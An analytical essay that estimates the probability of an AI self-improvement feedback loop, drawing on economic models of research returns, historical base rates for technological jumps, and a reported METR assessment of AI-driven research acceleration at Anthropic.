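Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons and task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding horizon growth that came from more computing power, the returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

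Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence. The returns to efficiency were above 1 in 56% of 200,000 draws and the returns to capability in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges don't represent beliefs about how likely each value is. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

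The capability figure may be too optimistic. It assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and that METR's tasks resemble AI research in length. In the shadow evaluations, agents managed the engineering but not the research, which suggests that length is a poor measure of what makes research hard.

Other simplifications make Tadepalli's model harder to compare with other forecasts. It would treat AI that chose experiments better than any person as only more efficient at that task, whereas such research taste is central to takeoff in the AI Futures Model. It also leaves out experimental compute. The 49% is therefore not a final estimate for the loop, but it is a good reason to discount the 74 to 86% that comes from Ho and Whitfill's intervals alone.

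### How fast the loop can turn

If the equation in Chan and colleagues' example held forever, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Ten years of software progress at today's pace is about 27 doublings, and the 27th would take roughly three hours. No company could design, train and deploy a new frontier model that quickly, so some limit would slow progress before that point.

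In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds that whether growth can become infinite in a finite time depends on how quickly the generation time, the length of each round of the loop, shrinks. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time increases without limit, so growth never becomes infinite, however much each round achieves. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could make rounds arbitrarily short.

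Progress could still be extremely fast if each round had a minimum length. If each round improved AI by the same percentage, growth would speed up until the rounds reached that minimum, then continue at a much faster exponential rate. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. The loop would easily meet the definition used for P(loop), even though progress would never become infinite.

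The minimum time per round could still be long enough to matter. If each round doubled software quality and took at least a month, the first six doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would take about 15 months and the remaining 21 would take a month each. Ten years of progress would take about three years, which is too long to count as the loop working. Larger gains per round would bring the total back under two years. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

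Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether growth will explode, because later rounds may behave differently. An *r* above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but forecasters also need to know whether *r* is rising or falling and how much shorter the rounds can get.

Chan and colleagues, citing the economist Philip Trammell's work on the limits of parallel research, warn that the equation may also fail when the research workforce becomes enormous. Economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, not the double-digit or higher rates of an intelligence explosion. Taken literally, a *λ* of 1.40 implies that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast. But researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and the hardware has a maximum speed. As the workforce grew, *λ* would fall, which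 could push *r* below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues report an early test of how quickly returns fall. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on spending for human contributors were much steadier, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a small model, so it is weak evidence about a whole company. But it fits the idea that spending more on the same agents soon exhausts the improvements they can find, though more capable agents might find others.

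Even a forecaster who knew every parameter could not predict the exact date of an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models research as ideas that arrive at random, but more often as AI improves. Applied to Chan and colleagues' example, the model gives an average of 19 months to the explosion. The standard deviation is about two and a half months if each idea improves software by 10%, and seven months if progress depends on rarer ideas that each double its quality. This randomness could shift the date by some months, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether *r* is above 1.

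### A range for P(loop)

For the loop to make ten years of progress in under two, AI first has to automate research. Then *r* has to be above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, experiments must not hold the research back, and the loop has to run fast enough for long enough. The table gives a low and a high probability for each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold. These probabilities are judgements based on the evidence above, not statistical estimates.

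| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates research well before 2045 | 80% | 95% |
| *r* is above 1 on existing chips | 50% | 85% |
| Experiments do not hold research back | 40% | 80% |
| The loop is fast and lasts long enough | 60% | 90% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **58%** |

The range for *r* runs from roughly Tadepalli's 49% to the average for normal distributions. The range for experiments is wide because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates contradict each other. That range leans slightly above even odds because researchers can already learn from small experiments and have a strong incentive to get better at doing so.

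P(loop) is therefore between about 10% and 60%, and the middle of each range gives a little under 30%. The conditions assume a fixed stock of chips, so buying new ones with AI revenue would raise these figures somewhat. A reader who lowers the chance for *r* because past progress relied on growing compute should avoid lowering the chance for experiments for the same reason.

Erdil's forecast of 10 to 20% and Kokotajlo's of above 50% span a similar range, although both were for a faster loop within three years. Estimates of *r* count against treating the loop as nearly certain or nearly impossible, but they can't show that either forecast is unreasonable.

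Tadepalli finds that better data on efficiency growth would reduce the uncertainty most. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. But a growth rate alone wouldn't show whether the gains came from more researchers or more experiments.

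The most useful measurement would therefore be how much faster efficiency improves when a company adds AI researchers without adding experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human staff. Companies could also, at lower cost, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra AI researchers achieved almost nothing without extra experiments, P(loop) would fall below 10%. If they didn't need extra experiments at all, P(loop) would rise to between about 25% and 70%, and most of the remaining disagreement would be about *r*.

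## What past bottlenecks and breakthroughs suggest

Forecasters who find a range of 10% to 60% for P(loop) too wide to use can take the outside view, which means setting aside the details of AI research and asking how earlier technologies developed. This approach relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a reference class of comparable past cases.

### The case for starting from history

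The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of treating AI like electricity and other general-purpose technologies. In September 2025 they argued again in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws then have to change around it. Each stage can only go so fast, so society can change slowly even while AI improves quickly. According to the magazine Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis, for example, have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

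Some of their evidence is about how people use AI. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. This is good evidence that most people change their habits slowly. But the self-improvement loop only requires a few AI companies to use AI for their own research, and those companies have more reason to do so than anyone else.

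Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement matters much to their argument. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that it would be no exception to the usual patterns if it happened. They argue that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, however, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it, which is hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't put AI in the same class as past technologies, because an intelligence explosion would also look gradual at first.

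A more general advantage of the outside view is that it includes obstacles nobody has thought of. The AI Futures Project modelled takeoff in detail and still left out the delay while a company trains its next model. A record of how long past technologies took includes delays of that kind.

### Research effort in chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, it fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

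"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell in almost every area it examined. It fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for research that reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies in the sample. Progress often stayed steady because research effort grew fast enough to offset the decline.

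AI researchers could move to a new approach when the current one stops improving, much as electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues tested whether new technologies keep research productivity from falling, using data on the whole US economy, which include those technologies' benefits. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. New technologies therefore didn't stop the decline, though they may have slowed it.

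This is strong evidence that AI research will also get harder. But a feedback loop can keep accelerating if each improvement adds enough research effort to compensate. Chip density grew by around 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. Dividing the first by the second gives returns to research effort of about 5, far above the 1 needed for acceleration. For the economy as a whole, productivity grew by only a percent or two a year while research effort grew by 4.3%, which puts the returns below a half. These figures are evidence for an explosion once AI does all the research if AI software resembles chips, but evidence against one if it resembles the whole economy.

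### How often progress jumps

Long-run averages can hide sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for them in 38 trends. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

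*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to at least a hundred. These came from 63 events, but many of the trends were too short or noisy to show clearly what would have happened otherwise. Only ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons, produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

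Almost a third of the trends had at least one of these clear jumps of a century's progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this is a loose upper bound for technology in general. The jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade. The two AI trends in the sample, image recognition and chess, had no jump of even ten years' progress, although the image data covered only 2010 to 2012.

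These numbers are a poor base rate for the loop, which requires much less than a century of progress. The definition used for P(loop) requires ten years of progress in under two, which would put AI a little over eight years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts might not count a jump that small.

A lasting change in the rate of progress is a closer comparison. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought their leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic passed 90 kelvin, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times as fast as before. The loop would have to make progress only about five times as fast.

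Some jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 they managed it, crossing about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace suggests that someone watching the speed of rockets could similarly have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. AI research may have a similar threshold if a few steps still need people until AI can do those too. Measuring which steps still need people would then give more warning than measuring the overall pace of progress.

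### Bottlenecks predicted for AI

People who predict that AI will stall usually point to a particular shortage. A shortage of computing power did hold AI back for about a quarter of a century. Researchers had a practical way to train neural networks with many layers by 1986, but such networks dominated image recognition only after one called AlexNet won a major contest in 2012. By then researchers had much faster chips and much larger collections of labelled images.

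AI companies have coped better with the shortage of data so far. According to Chan and colleagues, people are not adding text to the internet fast enough to sustain the present pace of AI progress beyond 2028. AI companies found a partial solution by having models attempt math and coding problems and learn from whether they succeeded. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, about four years before the expected shortage. Chan and colleagues think this method may also suit AI research. But fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world, so the shortage could still hold back general ability.

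People have also been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades. Bloom and colleagues' data show that the chip industry put it off with an enormous increase in research. An end to Moore's law would matter less to AI than it might seem, because much of the growth in AI computing power comes from buying more chips. Kwa's model assumes that this computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Doubling the density of chips every two years would provide 1.4-fold growth a year, or about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale.

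That makes chip supply and electricity more important, and factories and power stations take years to build. By late 2026 neither had obviously slowed AI progress, since METR's time horizons were doubling faster than before. But better training methods can raise horizons even when chips are scarce, so this doesn't show that supply is adequate. OpenAI's spending projections imply that computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028, and that slowdown would be a better test.

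Training time is another predicted limit. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms can shorten both experiments and training runs. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18. A company can use such savings to finish sooner or to train a larger model. Large training runs can still take months, so greater efficiency has not removed this limit.

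Nobody seems to have systematically counted the bottlenecks people predicted for AI and recorded what happened to each. The count would have to include every prediction made by a certain date, because people may remember the failed ones better. The few cases here suggest that bottlenecks tend to delay progress or make it more expensive without ending it. This fairly supports a forecast of AI by 2045, but it gives much less support to a forecast of a fast loop, because a bottleneck that takes three years to get around is enough to prevent ten years of progress from happening in under two.

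### How the reference class drives the answer

A base rate can look objective while depending almost entirely on which past cases count. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that may never have happened before, shows how large the effect can be. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is

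*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

Suppose each year of AI research is one attempt to build human-level AI. Researchers date the field's beginning to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there had been 70 failures. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 10/81 chance of success in the next ten years, or about 12%. But someone could reasonably argue that serious attempts began in 2012, when modern neural networks took over. With only 14 failures, the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%. The two calculations differ only in whether they count the 56 years before 2012.

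Both results also depend on a very strange assumption. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that Laplace's rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building human-level AI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

Davidson (2021) developed the method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to avoid this problem. The forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, the date when serious attempts began and what counts as an attempt. Another setting, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100, a hundred years of failure reduce the annual chance to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

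Davidson mostly used one virtual success. If the first-year chance is 1 in *m*, the chance of success in the next *k* years after *n* failures is then

*k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
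| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

With a more reasonable first-year chance, the starting date hardly matters. The first-year chance matters most, and it depends on another reference class. Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and at technologies that transformed work and society, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Seventy years of failure then change the forecast little. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the annual chance has fallen only to 1 in 370.

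The forecast also depends on what counts as an attempt. When Davidson counted each year as one attempt and gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success, he got a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2036. This rose to 8% when he counted attempts by growth in research effort, and to 15% when he counted them by growth in the computing power of the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so each year contained many attempts. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

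These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that human-level AI did not yet exist. That person would not know that AI can now finish software tasks that take people a week. Davidson meant the estimate as a starting point to be revised using other evidence, so it would be a mistake to quote 8% in 2026 as a current forecast.

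### Whether AI belongs in these classes

The main objection to all these comparisons is that no earlier technology did its own research. People ran the field trials that led to better seeds, and people had to invent the telephone after the telegraph. If AI takes over AI research, past rates of progress in AI and other technologies could be a poor guide to future progress in AI.

One answer is that earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. This feedback already existed during the decades Bloom and colleagues studied, yet the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers. Hanson made a similar point about tools in general in his debate with Yudkowsky.

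But better design software helped engineers without replacing them, so the number of engineers still limited the pace. Chan and colleagues think AI may take over more of the work. They estimate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, and we have no historical evidence of what happens when research effort grows so quickly.

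The objection therefore applies strongly to using history to predict how fast research effort will grow after automation. It applies less to predicting how much harder the research will get, because an AI also has to find the ideas that remain after people have found the easy ones. It hardly affects forecasts about factories, hospitals and laws, which change slowly for reasons that have little to do with who does AI research.

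### When direct evidence should take over

A base rate is most useful when nobody has yet observed the disputed step. Once someone has, forecasters should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 20 would raise a 3% chance of human-level AI within ten years to 38%, a 12% chance to 73% and a 40% chance to 93%. A ratio of 200 would raise them to 86%, 96% and 99%. The choice of reference class therefore still matters after moderate evidence, but can become almost irrelevant after strong evidence.

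Direct evidence about whether AI can do AI research should already count for far more than a base rate calculated from the years since 1956, because people can give AI systems research tasks and see how well they do. But longer time horizons and better coding have many of the same causes, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would exaggerate the evidence.

Nobody has seen AI take over AI research, so history still deserves some weight in judging whether progress will accelerate afterwards. Grace counted sharp changes in 15 of 38 technological trends. If a typical trend covered 150 years, that very roughly implies a 5% chance of a sharp change in a given trend over any twenty years, which is about the time left before 2045. That figure is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because some of the changes were smaller than the loop would produce and AI Impacts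 favoured trends likely to contain jumps.

Raising P(loop) from 5% to the mid-range figure of just under 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 8. The main evidence for raising it is the estimates of *r* for AI software and AI's growing role in research. If each is two to three times more likely if the loop will work than if it won't, and the two are roughly independent, their combined ratio is 4 to 9, which gives a probability of 17% to 32%. These ratios are judgements, but they suggest that someone who takes history seriously should put P(loop) somewhat below the mid-range figure, though well above 5%.

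Results from a fully automated research department would soon provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a company kept its stock of chips fixed and found that each of three successive doublings in software efficiency took clearly less time than the one before. If that result were 50 times as likely if the loop works than if it doesn't, it would raise even the 5% starting point to 72%. At the recent pace of one doubling every four and a half months, three doublings would take just over a year, or less if progress were accelerating.

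## What the speed-up inside AI companies shows

No AI company has handed its research over to AI completely, so nobody can yet check whether three successive doublings in software efficiency each come faster than the last. But by the autumn of 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at Anthropic for outsiders to look for a speed-up. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

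### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the staff did not try Anthropic's unreleased models and had not asked to.

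The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

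Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

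The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice METR made in the analysis. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which could make the comparison with other companies misleading.

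### Why METR credits AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps about 80% of the current acceleration. At that share, a total speed-up of 1.9 implies a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone, the figure Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecast. A total of 1.4 would imply only 1.3 from AI, and a total of 1.1 would imply almost no speed-up from AI. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

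AI progress has sped up this much before, at a time when AI did very little AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A good new training method can therefore nearly double the pace by itself. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the acceleration METR found comes on top of the earlier one.

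More computing power is another possible cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case the jump could be temporary. However, METR, which had access to the training compute figures, was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration, which is good evidence against this explanation. The paper also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. That is harder to dismiss, because AECI is Anthropic's index and the 1.4 for all developers is well below 1.9.

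A larger gap in the evidence concerns the kind of work AI has learned to do. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR measured tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and that AI may have improved much less at messier ones. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about the 2024 acceleration. The gap matters for the loop because the agents in the shadow evaluations were good at the engineering, which is easy to check, but failed at open-ended research. METR also understood that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life" suggesting that AI could do so soon.

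*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. This is probably the most important finding for the dispute about the loop, since sceptics expect a shortage of experiments or ideas to slow it down. Readers can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

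Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures or the forecasts it saw, but it could publish its main conclusions freely.

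The redactions are a reason to trust the findings less, but not to think they are wrong. Competitors would want to know which methods work and where research gets stuck, so Anthropic would have had a reason to remove that information whether or not it supported METR's conclusions. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different figure from the same data.

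The evaluators' conclusion is more credible because it went against their own forecasts, which makes confirmation bias less likely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest because one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

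A second METR document shows how much a company's public statements can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to detect further improvement.

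METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR published its review nearly four months after July 15. At 1.9 times the old pace, those months would bring about as much progress as seven months did before, so a forecaster who relies on public statements may be using information that is already well out of date.

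### What the companies report about themselves

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

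Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies a large gain for researchers. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose, he found that standard economic models put the uplift from coding agents alone above 2. Eight times as much code could mean far less than eight times as much research. For example, if research output is a weighted product of coding and everything else, and coding has a weight of one third, then eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. If AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would previously have bothered with, the true gain could be much smaller.

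Staff surveys give higher numbers, but they are less reliable. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal fourfold uplift very unlikely, because it would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI and have every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

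METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey, included in the company's February risk report, gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the wording poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's own survey of technical workers (METR, 2026) showed how much wording can matter. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People can finish tasks much faster without producing much more value, especially if they use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

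Anthropic's experiments are more informative because they don't depend on impressions. Each time the company releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week.

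Those agents designed their own experiments, which the sceptics might not have predicted. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Together with the shadow evaluations, this suggests that AI can make research progress when it has a score to raise, but it is much less clear whether it can do so without one.

Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that AI has better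 judgement than its researchers. But the improvement over five months is some evidence that AI's research taste can improve like its other skills.

According to Anthropic, even a conservative reading of its evidence, in which AI never acquires good taste, implies "compounding acceleration" because each person can direct far more work. That seems too strong. If choosing a direction is 5% of the work and people still have to do it at their usual speed, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its original speed. That would be an enormous gain, but the acceleration would stop there unless AI took over the remaining 5% or helped people do it faster.

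In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee the AI agents. It published a first set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extended the trend in the company's data and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation addresses only when research will be automated, and fully automated research could still run into diminishing returns.

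### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's doubling, if it is real, implies a much larger change in how fast Anthropic's researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to calculate how much larger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that AI progress comes from both training compute and better software, and that AI research speeds up only the software. If the two had contributed equally, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

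Better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company can't run more experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guessed that an uplift of about 10 would be needed by November. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. She stresses that a tenfold uplift is far more than a tenfold increase in staff, because it would be as though each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside.

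Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation depends on the loop staying above the self-sustaining threshold all the way to superintelligence.

How soon Anthropic makes ten years' worth of progress at the current pace depends heavily on how much each year's worth speeds up the next. The three scenarios here all start from the doubling METR measured. If the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress, the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and all ten just under two years. If the pace rises by only 10% each time, all ten take nearly seven years. If the pace stays the same, they take ten years.

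Cotra's own reasoning also shows how hard another doubling would be. If compute and software had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, going from twice to four times the old pace would require software to improve at seven times its original rate. Labour would have to be 49 times as productive, even if new ideas didn't get harder to find. The staff's estimates of their uplift rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in November. If they kept tripling every eight months, they would reach 49 in about ten more months. Cotra's extrapolation is therefore reasonable if the self-reports are accurate and keep rising at that rate, but both assumptions are doubtful.

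On a sceptical reading, a company gets a large one-time gain when its tools become good enough to use for most tasks. Progress would then settle at a faster rate, or slow down again as ideas got harder to find. Nothing METR published rules this out. A speed-up of 1.7 from AI is also consistent with a feedback loop less than half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

Revenue can mislead as independent evidence of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, which would have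 happened even if neither company's growth had accelerated.

### How far this should move the odds

A doubling of the pace is fairly likely whether or not the loop works. A strong loop has to double the pace at some point, but a weak loop can also double it, and Epoch AI's result for 2024 shows that the pace can nearly double without any loop.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a one-time doubling is 60% likely if the loop works and 40% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. If the forecaster starts with a 30% belief in the loop, the new probability is

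(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%.

That is a modest change for a finding that surprised many experts, but a surprising result favours a strong loop only if it was more likely with a strong loop than with a weak one. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. If the chance was 4% with a strong loop and 3% with a weak one, the ratio would be only 1.3. If the chance with a weak loop was 1%, the ratio would be 4 and P(loop) would rise from 30% to 63%. Forecasters who changed P(loop) a lot after METR's assessment should be able to explain why a weak loop was so unlikely to produce the same result.

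They have a better reason to change their dates. An AI that speeds up research by a factor of 1.7 in 2026 makes forecasts of fully automated research in the early 2030s look late, whether or not the loop then takes off. In the calculation that combines forecasts with and without the loop, both sets of dates should therefore move earlier, and the weight on the loop should rise a little.

Continued acceleration would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that, if the loop works, there is a 50% chance that the pace keeps rising for another year while a company's computing power stays constant, and that the chance is only 10% if the loop doesn't work. Observing this rise would multiply the odds that the loop works by 5, raising a 30% belief to 68%. Someone who had already moved from 30% to 39% because of the first doubling would go to 76%, provided that the 50% and 10% already take that doubling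 into account. If the pace didn't rise further, the same person should go down to 26%, slightly below their original 30%.

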